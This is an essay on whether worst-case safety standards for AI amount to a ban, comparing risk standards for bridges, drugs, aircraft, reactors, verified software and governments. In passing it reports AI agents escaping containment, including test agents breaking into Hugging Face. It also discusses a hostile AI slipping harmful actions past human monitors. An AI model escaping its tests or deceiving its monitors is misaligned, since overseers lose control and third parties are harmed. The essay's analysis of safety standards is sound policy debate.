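# The objection that no technology or institution could meet a worst-case safety standard for AI

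## What the objection claims and what "worst-case" can mean

People who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree first about what would count as safe. Some judge an AI system by whether any path to catastrophe remains open, however narrow. Others judge it by how it behaves in tests and ordinary use, fix the problems they find, and trust it more as its track record grows. The second group raises the worst-case objection against the first. They argue that no bridge, drug, computer program or government ever came with an assurance that nothing could go terribly wrong, so anyone who asks AI developers for that assurance is in effect asking for a ban.

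In this dispute, optimists think ordinary trial and correction can make advanced AI acceptably safe. Pessimists expect catastrophe unless development changes course, and they usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Castro (2025) took the optimists' side in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, dismissing proposals for a ban as speculation and recommending incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. Pessimists answer that monitoring helps only if people survive an accident and can learn from it.

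### Four standards and one dam

"Worst-case" safety standards vary widely in strictness. The strictest, the no-failure-route standard, requires that a system have no possible path to catastrophe, however unlikely. A path with a one-in-a-trillion chance disqualifies a system just as a path with a one-in-ten chance does. The objection is to this standard.

A conditional proof is a mathematical proof that a system cannot fail in a stated way if stated assumptions hold. The guarantee applies only when those assumptions are true.

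A risk ceiling is a numerical limit on the probability of a specified harm over a specified period or amount of use. Setting the ceiling above zero means accepting some chance of the harm, up to that limit. Under a risk-benefit test, a regulator sets no numerical limit in advance and accepts a risk when the expected benefits outweigh it.

An invented case shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a company writes software to run the gates of a large dam, and its engineers know of two ways it could release a disastrous flood. All three water-level sensors could fail together and report low water, or a processor fault could turn a command to close the gates into a command to open them. Each failure has a one in ten million chance of happening per year, and either flood would kill 5,000 people. The software also times ordinary releases better than the present crew does, which saves two people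 a year from drowning downstream.

Under the no-failure-route standard the software fails. It would still fail if the engineers made both routes a thousand times less likely.

The program can pass with a conditional proof. A mathematician might prove that it never opens the gates far enough to exceed the safe flow, provided that the sensors report the true water level and the processor carries out every instruction correctly. Each of the two known dangers is a case in which one of those assumptions is false, so the proof remains valid but doesn't rule out either danger.

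The two chances add up to about two in ten million per year, which is well under a risk ceiling of one in a million but over a ceiling of one in ten million. Each route alone is exactly at the lower ceiling, so a company that reported its routes separately could make the software look compliant when it isn't.

The software easily passes the risk-benefit test. A two-in-ten-million chance each year of 5,000 deaths is 0.001 expected deaths a year, or an average of one death per thousand years, while the software saves 2,000 people over the same period. But if the present crew already times the releases just as well and runs no comparable risk of a disastrous flood, the software adds risk without any benefit. It then fails the risk-benefit test, even though its failure rate is unchanged and still below the one-in-a-million ceiling.

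Residual risk is the risk that remains after a system has passed its standard. Here it is two in ten million a year, and only the no-failure-route standard leaves none.

Many optimists rely on a typical-case standard, which is looser than any of these. Under it, people trust a system because it has behaved well in ordinary use and testing. Ten years without a flood would satisfy it. But software a thousand times more dangerous than this would also get through ten years without a flood about 998 times in 1,000, so when a disaster is rare, ten years without one is weak evidence of safety.

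All these figures assume that the sensors fail by chance and not through sabotage. If a saboteur learns how to feed false readings to all three sensors, the figure of one in ten million no longer measures the danger, because it was the chance of a coincidence. The danger then depends on whether such a route exists and whether the saboteur can find it. This difference is central to *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on why researchers make pessimistic assumptions. If ten clever people check every action proposed by an AI with hostile aims, the AI will probably still find a harmful action that they miss. Such actions are a tiny share of all possible actions, but that offers little protection when the AI is searching for them. In that situation the essay recommends a search for systems "which we can strongly argue are infallible", which comes close to the no-failure-route standard.

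The same essay contrasts this with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, which does not select for dangerous AIs. If half of the systems it might produce were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one, so the risk would depend on how common bad outcomes are rather than on whether any are possible. Cryptographers use the worst case in another way. They assume an eavesdropper on every line because a method that works under that assumption works everywhere. They don't claim that somebody is in fact listening, or that people should stop sending messages until nobody is. The objection concerns only the position that governments should forbid whatever fails a worst-case test. A researcher can reject that position and still adopt worst-case assumptions as a working method, or believe that an intelligent opponent makes them realistic.

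### How much risk, how much evidence, and from whom

A ceiling specifies only how much risk is acceptable, so two regulators who agree on one can still disagree about a system. They also need to agree on how strong the evidence must be that the system stays under the ceiling, and on the burden of proof, which determines who must supply that evidence and who loses if it is missing.

Suppose the dam software's risk of causing a disaster must be no more than one in a million per year. To confirm this with 95 percent confidence by observation alone, an inspector would need about three million years of operation without a disaster, since software exactly at the ceiling has a 5 percent chance of lasting that long. The evidence therefore has to come from tests of the parts and a model of how they might fail together, and a competent engineer may distrust the model. If the inspector rejects it, the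 outcome under the same ceiling depends on who carries the burden of proof. The software stays off if the company must prove that it meets the ceiling, but can run if objectors must prove that it doesn't.

Writers on AI often confuse these matters, and the wording of the open letter at the centre of the 2023 dispute made that easy. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest language model. During the pause, the laboratories were to work on shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a criminal trial, "beyond a reasonable doubt" describes how sure a jury must be. The phrase concerns the strength of the evidence and leaves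 open how much risk a system may carry and still count as safe. The footnote to it cites a principle that AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which concerns the amount of risk and evidently allows a reasonable one. The signers also wrote that confidence in a system should increase with the size of its potential effects, so they set no single standard of evidence for all AI.

Environmental lawyers have argued for decades over similar wording in the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a threat before science has settled whether it is real. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quoted two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This lowers the evidence a government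 needs before it acts but does not assign the burden of proof. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 added that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The strong version described in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* reverses the burden in the same way and also drops the restriction to serious or irreversible damage.

Sunstein objected that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Both inaction and regulation carry risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. Keeping the software off at the dam lets two people a year drown, and an official who applied the no-failure-route standard to that choice as well would have to forbid it. The standard gives guidance only to someone who has already decided which option is the cautious one. Pessimists can avoid this problem by reserving the rule for exceptionally large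 catastrophes, which leaves open whether AI belongs in that class.

In late 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, disagreed over the burden of proof in *Superintelligence*, a debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Tegmark wanted companies to make the case for safety before release, as drug makers do, and he cited a limit of one reactor meltdown in 10,000 years as a model. Ball placed a "high burden of proof" on anyone who proposes such a licensing system, because he expected its costs to be enormous. They also differed widely on the risk. Ball guessed a chance of about 0.01 percent that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90 percent if AI development continues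 without anything like a drug regulator. Even if both men accepted the same ceiling on risk, say one in a thousand, they would reach opposite verdicts, so a good part of their apparent disagreement about standards is about facts.

### The objection as five premises

With the terms fixed, the objection runs as follows.

1. Pessimists demand a no-failure-route standard for AI.
2. No technology or institution meets that standard.
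3. A requirement that nobody can meet is a ban.
4. People rightly accept technologies and institutions that fail the standard.
5. AI does not differ from them in a way that matters.

Therefore pessimists should drop the demand.

Premises 4 and 5 are nearly enough to support the conclusion on their own. If people are right to live with bridges and governments that have some path to disaster, and AI is like them in the ways that matter, then people should accept AI on the same terms. Premises 2 and 3 add the accusation that a request which sounds like a safety rule is really a prohibition. A pessimist who openly wants a prohibition can accept both premises without weakening their position. Premise 1 concerns what certain people have asked for, and if it is false, the rest of the argument refutes a demand that nobody made.

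The argument also depends on using "worst-case" in the same sense throughout. If the standard is a risk ceiling rather than the absence of any route to failure, premise 2 fails, since the imaginary dam software already meets a ceiling of one in a million. If the standard is strong evidence from the developer, premise 2 becomes an open question about what researchers can measure. An optimist who answers "prove it is safe" with "nothing is perfectly safe" may have changed the subject from evidence to risk, though the pessimist may have invited this by not saying how safe is safe enough.

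### The objection in its authors' words

The argument is older than modern AI. On 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter against what he called trial without error. He understood his opponents to want no new activity permitted without a guarantee against mistakes. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) replied that such a rule would stop all new activities, including nuclear power: "Certainly the steam engine would never have survived such a test." He added that trying to prove that no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because the investigator has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another. He also thought the rule would be bad for safety, because engineers make later models safer by learning from the faults of early ones, and fewer trials leave more faults undiscovered.

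Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, or preventing harms beforehand, from resilience, or recovering from them afterwards. He asked for a balance in which planners guard against the likeliest and most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they come. Pessimists about AI could accept nearly all of this but object that recovery from an AI disaster might be impossible. Libertarian writers continued to use the phrase "trial without error", which Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous* criticizes for placing "insuperable demands on the knowledge of regulators".

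In March 2023, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist spending the year at OpenAI to work on AI safety, applied the argument to AI in a blog post answering the pause letter. He asked that any halt to AI scaling, the training of ever larger models, at least rest on a coherent argument, and he put four questions to the signers. Would their reasoning have applied to "basically any nascent technology", such as the printing press, radio, airplanes or the internet? Why should the pause last six months, rather than six weeks or six years? When would anyone know that it was safe to resume, or at least that pausing had become riskier than continuing, and why would the precautionary principle not apply forever? Had some of the signers not been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier?

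His question about earlier inventions condenses premises 4 and 5. He assumes the world was right to go ahead with the printing press and asks what makes AI different. His question about resuming is the core of premise 3, since a pause with no possible end is a ban. But in the same sentence he offered the signers a less demanding way to end the pause. He proposed a risk-benefit test by asking when the risks of pausing exceed the risks of continuing, and anyone who accepts that test is no longer asking for the absence of every failure route.

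Aaronson named one group that could answer these questions consistently, the followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. On his account, they would say that AI is unlike any earlier technology "because it could become to us as we are to orangutans", and that scaling becomes safe only when people understand their AIs so deeply that they can "mathematically explain why they won't do anything bad". This is Aaronson's paraphrase, not their own statement, and it leaves unclear whether the explanation could rest on assumptions. An explanation with stated assumptions would be a conditional proof, while one with none would amount to the no-failure-route standard.

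One of his readers, commenting as Damian, answered the questions. He wrote that he would have paused radio only if engineers who kept adding vacuum tubes had found after a month or two that the sets could transcribe the thoughts of mammals, and nobody understood how. He called a demand for zero risk before resuming "impossible and absurd". He wanted a pause until researchers could measure the danger, after which people could negotiate how much of it to accept. Damian was ambivalent about the letter and did not consider himself a doomer, so he can't stand in for committed pessimists, but his answer shows that someone can favour a pause, give it a definite end, and reject premise 1 for himself.

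Aaronson has since moved much closer to Yudkowsky's view. In a 2025 piece about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he was still much less sure of doom than they were but said he was convinced that governments need a more cautious approach. By September 2026 he had gone further, writing in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson 2026) that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization in their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. He changed his mind because of events that included AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving famous mathematical problems. Those events count against premise 5, that AI is a technology like the others, but they don't make his question about when a pause would end any easier to answer.

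Ronald Bailey, science correspondent for the magazine Reason, made the charge more bluntly in June 2023. The signers had written that developers should build powerful AI only once people are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, replied that this "amounts to a requirement for nearly perfect foresight, which humans demonstrably lack". He cited failed predictions, such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell's odds of three to one against humans surviving to the end of the twentieth century and the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast that famine would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. Bailey preferred the approach OpenAI had described, in which a company releases weaker systems first and learns from them, so that nobody has only "one shot to get it right".

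This reads too much into the letter. "Manageable" risks still exist, and a person can be confident without being certain. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) also denied that the organisers wanted a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. Bailey gave the failed prophecies too much weight as well. A list of past forecasts of human extinction can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success. And if people are bad at foreseeing harm, they are presumably no better at foreseeing its absence. But Bailey was partly right. It is a great deal to ask that people be confident beforehand that a general-purpose technology will have positive effects, and it is fair to doubt whether anyone could have been that confident about electricity. The signers may have asked for more evidence than anyone could collect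 before the systems exist.

Ball's version in the 2025 debate is the most careful of these, because he explained what regulators do instead. He said that nobody can prove a negative, and that the Federal Aviation Administration does not make a manufacturer prove that its plane won't crash. It requires positive statements about the parts, such as that the metal of a turbine meets a technical standard. Ball doubted that anyone yet knew which statements to require for an AI system that can do almost anything. He added that he would support a test with an agreed threshold if someone could formulate one, and he guessed that the laboratories would run it without a law. So his dispute with Tegmark was hardly about zero risk. A cruder form of the argument appears in RealClearMarkets' *AI Doomsayers Shouldn't Fear Human Progress* (2023), where today's critics, transported to 1908, demand a ban on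 cars "until they are safe". Car crashes, however, killed only a few people at a time, so society survived to invent the seat belt.

Each premise needs different evidence. What pessimists have written and signed decides premise 1, that they demand the absence of every failure route. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers asked for a prohibition that would end on stated conditions, most directly tests premise 3, that an unmeetable requirement is a ban. Premise 5, that AI is not different in a way that matters, depends on whether a loss without limit would justify zero tolerance. It also depends on estimates of what people would lose by delaying superintelligence, since AI might also differ in the good it could do. The losses caused by strict and lenient rules in nuclear power, medicine and driving test premise 4, that people are right to accept things that fail the standard.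 Premise 2, that nothing meets the standard, covers both institutions and technologies. The evidence on institutions is how governments and other human institutions behave, and the evidence on technologies is what engineers and drug regulators promise when they call a bridge, a medicine or a program safe.

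## Whether bridges, drugs and software meet it

Bridge engineers choose an acceptable probability of failure and make the beams strong enough to meet it. Drug regulators, aircraft makers and nuclear inspectors use other rules, but none of them guarantees the absence of every route to disaster either. All these rules therefore readily support premise 2, that nothing meets a no-failure-route standard. They give less support to the rest of the objection, because most of them require much more than a clean record so far.

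### Bridges

European designers follow the Eurocodes, a common set of standards for buildings and civil engineering, and measure safety with the reliability index, β. For example, a hypothetical girder might have an average strength of 200 tonnes, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12 tonnes because batches of steel vary. The heaviest load on it in 50 years averages 124 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 16. Strength therefore exceeds load by an average of 76 tonnes. If strength and load vary independently, the standard deviation of this margin is √(12² + 16²) = 20 tonnes. The girder breaks if the margin falls below zero, which is 76 ÷ 20 = 3.8 standard deviations below the average, so its reliability index is 3.8.

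*Reliability*, a chapter of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), relates the reliability index β to the probability of failure P by β = −Φ⁻¹(P), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. Equivalently, P = Φ(−β), so a β of 3.8 corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

The Eurocode target reliability index for ordinary structures over 50 years is also 3.8. According to *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, by Markova, Sousa and colleagues, the Eurocodes recommend indices for three classes of structure, based on the consequences of a failure. The index is 3.3 where a collapse would do little harm, which means 48 failures per 100,000, and 4.3 where it would do a great deal, which means slightly under one per 100,000.

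A country that built 100,000 bridges exactly to the middle target should expect about seven to fail in 50 years. A higher index would lower that number but not to zero, because the tail of a normal distribution has no end.

Seven is only a nominal figure. The target applies to a single structural member, and a bridge has many. If each bridge had ten girders that varied independently and were exactly at the target, and the loss of any one brought the bridge down, the expected number of failures would be about seventy. Real bridges often do better, because neighbouring members can carry a broken one's load. More seriously, the calculation covers variation in loads and materials but not blunders, such as a misread drawing or a missing row of bolts. The Eurocode itself notes that real failures depend heavily on human error, so β does not necessarily indicate how often structures actually fail.

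Collapse records support this. In 2003 the engineers Kumalasari Wardhana and Fabian Hadipriono published a count of 503 bridge failures in the United States between 1989 and 2000. That is about 42 a year among nearly 600,000 bridges, or roughly 7 in 100,000 every year, which is about as many as the Eurocode target allows in fifty years. The comparison is rough, since many of these bridges were old, they were designed to other codes, and the count includes damage short of total collapse. But the causes explain much of the gap. Floods and scour caused about half the failures. Scour is the washing away of the riverbed around a bridge's foundations, and stronger girders do not protect against it. Overloading and collisions caused about another fifth.

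### Drugs

Drug regulators set no general ceiling on risk. A side effect that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs each drug's benefits against its risks for the patients and the use named on the label. Its reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how good the evidence of benefit is, what the drug's risks are, and how doctors could manage them.

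Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, shows how dangerous a drug can be and still pass the test. In 1975 doctors in Finland reported that eight patients had died after taking it. The drug can cause agranulocytosis, a severe loss of white blood cells that leaves patients with little defence against infection. Its maker withdrew it in several countries, yet the FDA approved it in 1989. The agency relied largely on a six-week trial by John Kane and colleagues in 268 patients whom other drugs had not helped. Thirty percent of those on clozapine improved, against 4 percent on an older drug. The FDA restricted clozapine to such patients and required regular blood tests. When Jose Alvir and colleagues followed 11,555 American patients in the early 1990s, 73 developed agranulocytosis and two died of it.

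The FDA approved a drug that it knew would probably kill some patients, because it expected more of them to benefit. The label still warns of this risk, although in 2025 the agency ended the programme that required pharmacies to check for a blood test before dispensing the drug.

Regulators also expect to discover dangers after approval. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a one in four chance of appearing even once in a trial of 3,000 people. In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported that serious safety problems had come to light after approval for 71 of the 222 new drugs, about a third, that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. The agency added 61 of its strongest warnings and issued 59 other safety notices, and manufacturers withdrew three drugs from the market. These figures may show a system that finds and corrects its mistakes, but it finds them through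 injuries to patients. That is bearable only because no single drug injures everybody before doctors notice.

### Aircraft and reactors

Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung surveyed these limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) to see what AI developers might borrow. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

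That number applies to each type of failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one such accident per ten million flight-hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight-hours. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year could therefore have five catastrophic system failures a year and still comply. The limit doesn't cover accidents caused by pilot error, bad weather or hijackings.

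Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, hold up aviation as a model for AI regulation and write that no commercial aircraft is on record as having crashed through a failure of software certified under DO-178, the standard for airborne software. That record is impressive, but it leaves out crashes in which the software worked as specified, such as those of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both, flight-control software kept pushing the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The one-in-a-billion ceiling protects people only against failures that have been identified and rated correctly. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would counter a malfunction of this system within seconds, so they rated it as less than catastrophic and never held it to that ceiling.

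According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Someone who lived beside a plant for 50 years would have about a one in 200 chance of dying because of it at the upper limit, and about one in 20,000 at the lower limit.

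Both bounds concern the risk to one person. They don't limit how many people a single accident may kill or how much land it may contaminate, and the regulator has separate targets for large accidents. They also differ from the limit Tegmark cited, one meltdown in 10,000 years, because a reactor can melt down without killing anyone outside the plant. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, which is too few to confirm the lower bound, so the evidence has to come from models of how pumps, valves and operators fail, as it did for the imaginary dam.

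### Software with a proof

Most programs have no estimated probability of failure. In *Security Mindset*, a computer security specialist with more than twenty years in the field guesses that only a few non-trivial programs could survive a year in which anyone who found a flaw could claim a million dollars. One of the essay's section headings, "Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible", goes too far. The section relies on a theorem that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). People can still prove things about particular programs, and they have done so.

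The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what all the other programs on a machine may do. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) wrote a precise description of how the kernel should behave, then proved that its code always follows that description. In outline, they showed that every step the code can take matches a step the description allows. If the description contains no crash, the code can't crash, whatever requests it receives from other programs. The proof covers all inputs, including those no one has thought to test, and a computer checked each line of it. According to *seL4 verification*, a set of technical notes, the work took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

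seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* openly lists what the kernel's developers had to take for granted. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code, written directly in the processor's instructions, are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have loaded the kernel properly. It also assumes that the hardware works as advertised and has not been tampered with, and that any other devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or work correctly. For the part that deals with virtual memory, the developers had to check by hand that they had listed every necessary condition, and they ask readers to trust that they did.

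The developers know that one of their assumptions is false. The proof that secrets don't leak from one program to another assumes that the mathematical model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could escape. The model leaves out timing, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret from how long a computation takes. The theorem is still valid, but only for the channels in the model. The developers add that the proof no longer applies if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, and that even with mathematical proof "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

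Such proofs have since become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random input to see whether it crashes, and turned each one into a theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem states that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could never cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of a proof checker named Rocq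 confirmed them.

These theorems cover 239 specific entry points to the libraries, not everything the libraries do. They also assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Few of the computers that use these libraries have RISC-V chips, but proofs are beginning to cover more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a far more common type of processor whose instructions are harder to model.

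A library can satisfy a theorem that rules out crashes and still give wrong answers. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore wants people to say which properties of a program have been verified instead of calling it "formally verified software". He welcomes the new proofs but points out that a human still has to check the definitions and the model of the machine, and that an error in either can invalidate the whole result. Other researchers spent years doing this for seL4. Claude's proofs for the libraries run to about a billion lines of Rocq by his account, and the volume of verified software is growing faster than the number of people able to judge whether the theorems mean what they seem to mean.

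All of these are conditional proofs, and the mathematics can't show that their assumptions are true. A conditional proof can still help establish a risk ceiling. If the failure can happen only when some assumption is false, its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption is false. The proof for the dam software helped in this way by limiting the danger to faults in the sensors and the processor, whose probabilities engineers could then measure.

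### Where premise 2 holds

Bridges, drugs and software do not meet the no-failure-route standard in their own fields, and it is hard to see how any physical system could. A guarantee about a bridge or a computer depends on assumptions about materials, surroundings and users that people can check only by observation, which never gives certainty. So premise 2 is true on the strictest reading.

On the other readings, the objection is false. Aircraft makers and bridge designers routinely work to risk ceilings, and a kernel and 123 libraries have proofs that hold under stated assumptions. The bridge records show that a structure can meet a ceiling in its design and exceed it once built, but that doesn't make the ceiling meaningless.

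The premise also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A bridge can fail in ways that kill the people on it, but not in ways that kill everyone on Earth. If "catastrophe" means human extinction, nearly every technology meets the no-failure-route standard without any engineering, because it can't do that much damage. A pessimist could say that they are only asking superintelligence to meet a standard that bridges already meet. This reply has some force, but it doesn't show that anyone could build a superintelligence that meets the standard. Nuclear weapons and research on dangerous viruses would arguably fail it too.

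### What engineers know that AI developers don't

Pessimists have another answer, in which they accept all of the objection's claims about bridges. Engineers can estimate how likely a bridge is to fail because they know what counts as a failure, roughly what loads to expect, and how earlier bridges collapsed. AI developers have much less of this knowledge.

Manheim (2023), in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, begins with the definition of failure. A metal rod is rated to carry a certain load for a certain time within a range of temperatures. Inspectors can test it under those conditions, and if it bends too far, it fails. Nobody has written a comparable specification of what a language model must never do and where people must not use it. Testers look for the kinds of failure they already know about, and new kinds keep turning up. Manheim argues that if a company can't describe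 a result that would make its model unsafe, its statement that the model is safe has no content.

Manheim's readers raised good objections. One pointed out that a rod in a car is exactly as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. Another observed that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, though no standard for bears exists. A third argued that testers learn something when they try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail, even without a formal specification. Manheim partly conceded. He suggested a clumsier title, saying that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without an idea of what being unsafe in that respect would mean, and he accepted that the idea could be informal.

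This weaker claim seems logically right to me, but it is also easier to satisfy. Everyone agrees that a system which kills most of the life on Earth is unsafe, so a definition of failure already exists for the worst outcomes. Developers lack the equivalent of the load tables, so they don't know which circumstances would cause such a failure or how likely those circumstances are. Manheim also never demanded perfection, since a rod with a rating can still break.

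AI has no equivalent of an engineer's load tables, and this gap is a large part of what *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes. Risk managers normally start by defining what a product is for, who will use it and what counts as part of the system. The most capable AI models have no settled purpose, and what they can do changes with the wording of a request and with the tools and software connected to them. Levy and Perl cite tests in which leading language models switched between refusing and granting harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after trivial changes to the phrasing.

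Researchers have verified exact properties of small neural networks, including one of about 300 neurons for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but Levy and Perl say the computation becomes unmanageable beyond a few thousand neurons. They propose a risk ceiling instead. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, and statisticians would estimate the failure rate from random samples within that range. On small networks where an exact answer was available, their sampling method came within 1 percent of it. The method could suit a system with a single task, such as automatic braking. It is a poor fit for a general-purpose model, because nobody can say what a representative sample of its future uses would look like and the method doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Koessler and colleagues want companies to set risk ceilings for advanced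 AI but not to base decisions on them alone, because risk estimates are still so unreliable.

### Safety as a process of correction

Optimists can reply that bridge builders didn't have load tables at the beginning either. The Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in a storm in 1879 with a train on it. Its designer had made no special allowance for wind, and engineers allowed for it much more carefully afterwards. Pessimists say AI lacks this kind of knowledge, but other fields gained it by building things and watching some of them fail.

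Hanania (2026) takes this view of AI in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*. He calls alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, "a process, not an endpoint". He was writing after AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks most of the alarming AI incidents happened in tests without the usual protections. Judging AI by them, he argues, is like concluding that cars are inherently unsafe from crash tests run without seatbelts, airbags or automatic braking. He adds that the risks of a new technology usually become clear quickly, as they did for railways, cars and aeroplanes.

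He is right that a test without safeguards doesn't measure the risk of ordinary use. But the analogy fits the Hugging Face incident badly, because the agents got out of the test and into a real company's systems, more like a test car that leaves the track and hits a house. His point about speed also has exceptions. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, but nobody worked out until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Early harms are a good guide to later ones only if the technology stays much the same. Cars still kill people in the way the first ones did, whereas a weak AI system may be unable to do the things that would make a strong one dangerous.

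Fixing a flaw also takes more than seeing it cause a failure. *Security Mindset* describes how its author, a security specialist, tested one organisation's software every year and reported the same flaw each time, because the developers kept blocking the latest attack instead of repairing the cause. The software industry needed a great many examples of that flaw before it understood the proper fix. The essay raises the concern that researchers may not get many examples with advanced AI, since the first serious one could kill them.

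Hanania's answer therefore works for failures that people can see, survive and fix before the next model arrives. These include much of what goes wrong with AI today, and demanding load tables in advance for them would be unreasonable. His answer doesn't work for a first failure that nobody recovers from. Even recoverable failures may not be fixed in time. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) accepts that safety will attract more effort as AI takes on more critical work, but warns that markets and other human institutions adapt more slowly than the technology advances.

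## Whether governments and other human institutions meet it

Governments are a better example for the optimists' argument than bridges, because a government can kill far more people than a bridge collapse can. Nine states hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads. Hardly anyone thinks people should do without government until someone proves it safe, yet no constitution rules out war or tyranny. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Stormtroopers filled the building and the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding, but the vote exceeded the two-thirds majority that the constitution required.

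Living under a government and living without one are both dangerous, so a standard that allows no route to failure would forbid both. Sunstein made the same objection to the strong precautionary principle. AI differs somewhat because people already live without superintelligence and could continue to do so, though they would still face any dangers of living without it and forgo any benefits it would bring.

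### Rulers who are not angels

James Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, defended the proposed US Constitution without claiming that it would produce good rulers. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and the men who govern are no better than anyone else. He therefore wanted each branch of government to have both the legal powers and the personal motives to resist the others. An ambitious president and an ambitious Congress would each guard their own powers, and the public would benefit even if neither cared about it. Madison still considered elections the main control and treated these rivalries as "auxiliary precautions".

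Madison expected the precautions to fail sometimes as well. He doubted that giving the president an absolute veto over laws would be safe or sufficient, since a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. He also discussed two ways to stop a majority from oppressing a minority. A country could set up a power independent of society, such as a hereditary king, but that ruler might side with the oppressors or turn against both groups. Alternatively, it could contain so many different interests that an unjust majority became "very improbable, if not impracticable". Madison preferred the second, which makes oppression unlikely but not impossible.

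In his own country, the remaining failures were severe. The Constitution left about 700,000 people in slavery in 1790. The system eventually corrected this failure, its worst, but only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, and generations too late for most of the victims.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued for correction more directly. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) asked how to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed and how to keep them from doing too much harm in the meantime. He thought philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule instead. His answer was a constitution under which a majority can vote the government out. He didn't think the majority would always be right, or even usually, and he considered it "hard, if not impossible" to write a constitution that safeguards against mistakes. He noted that many constitutions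 allow fundamental changes by a two-thirds or three-quarters majority, and so provide for a vote to abolish democracy.

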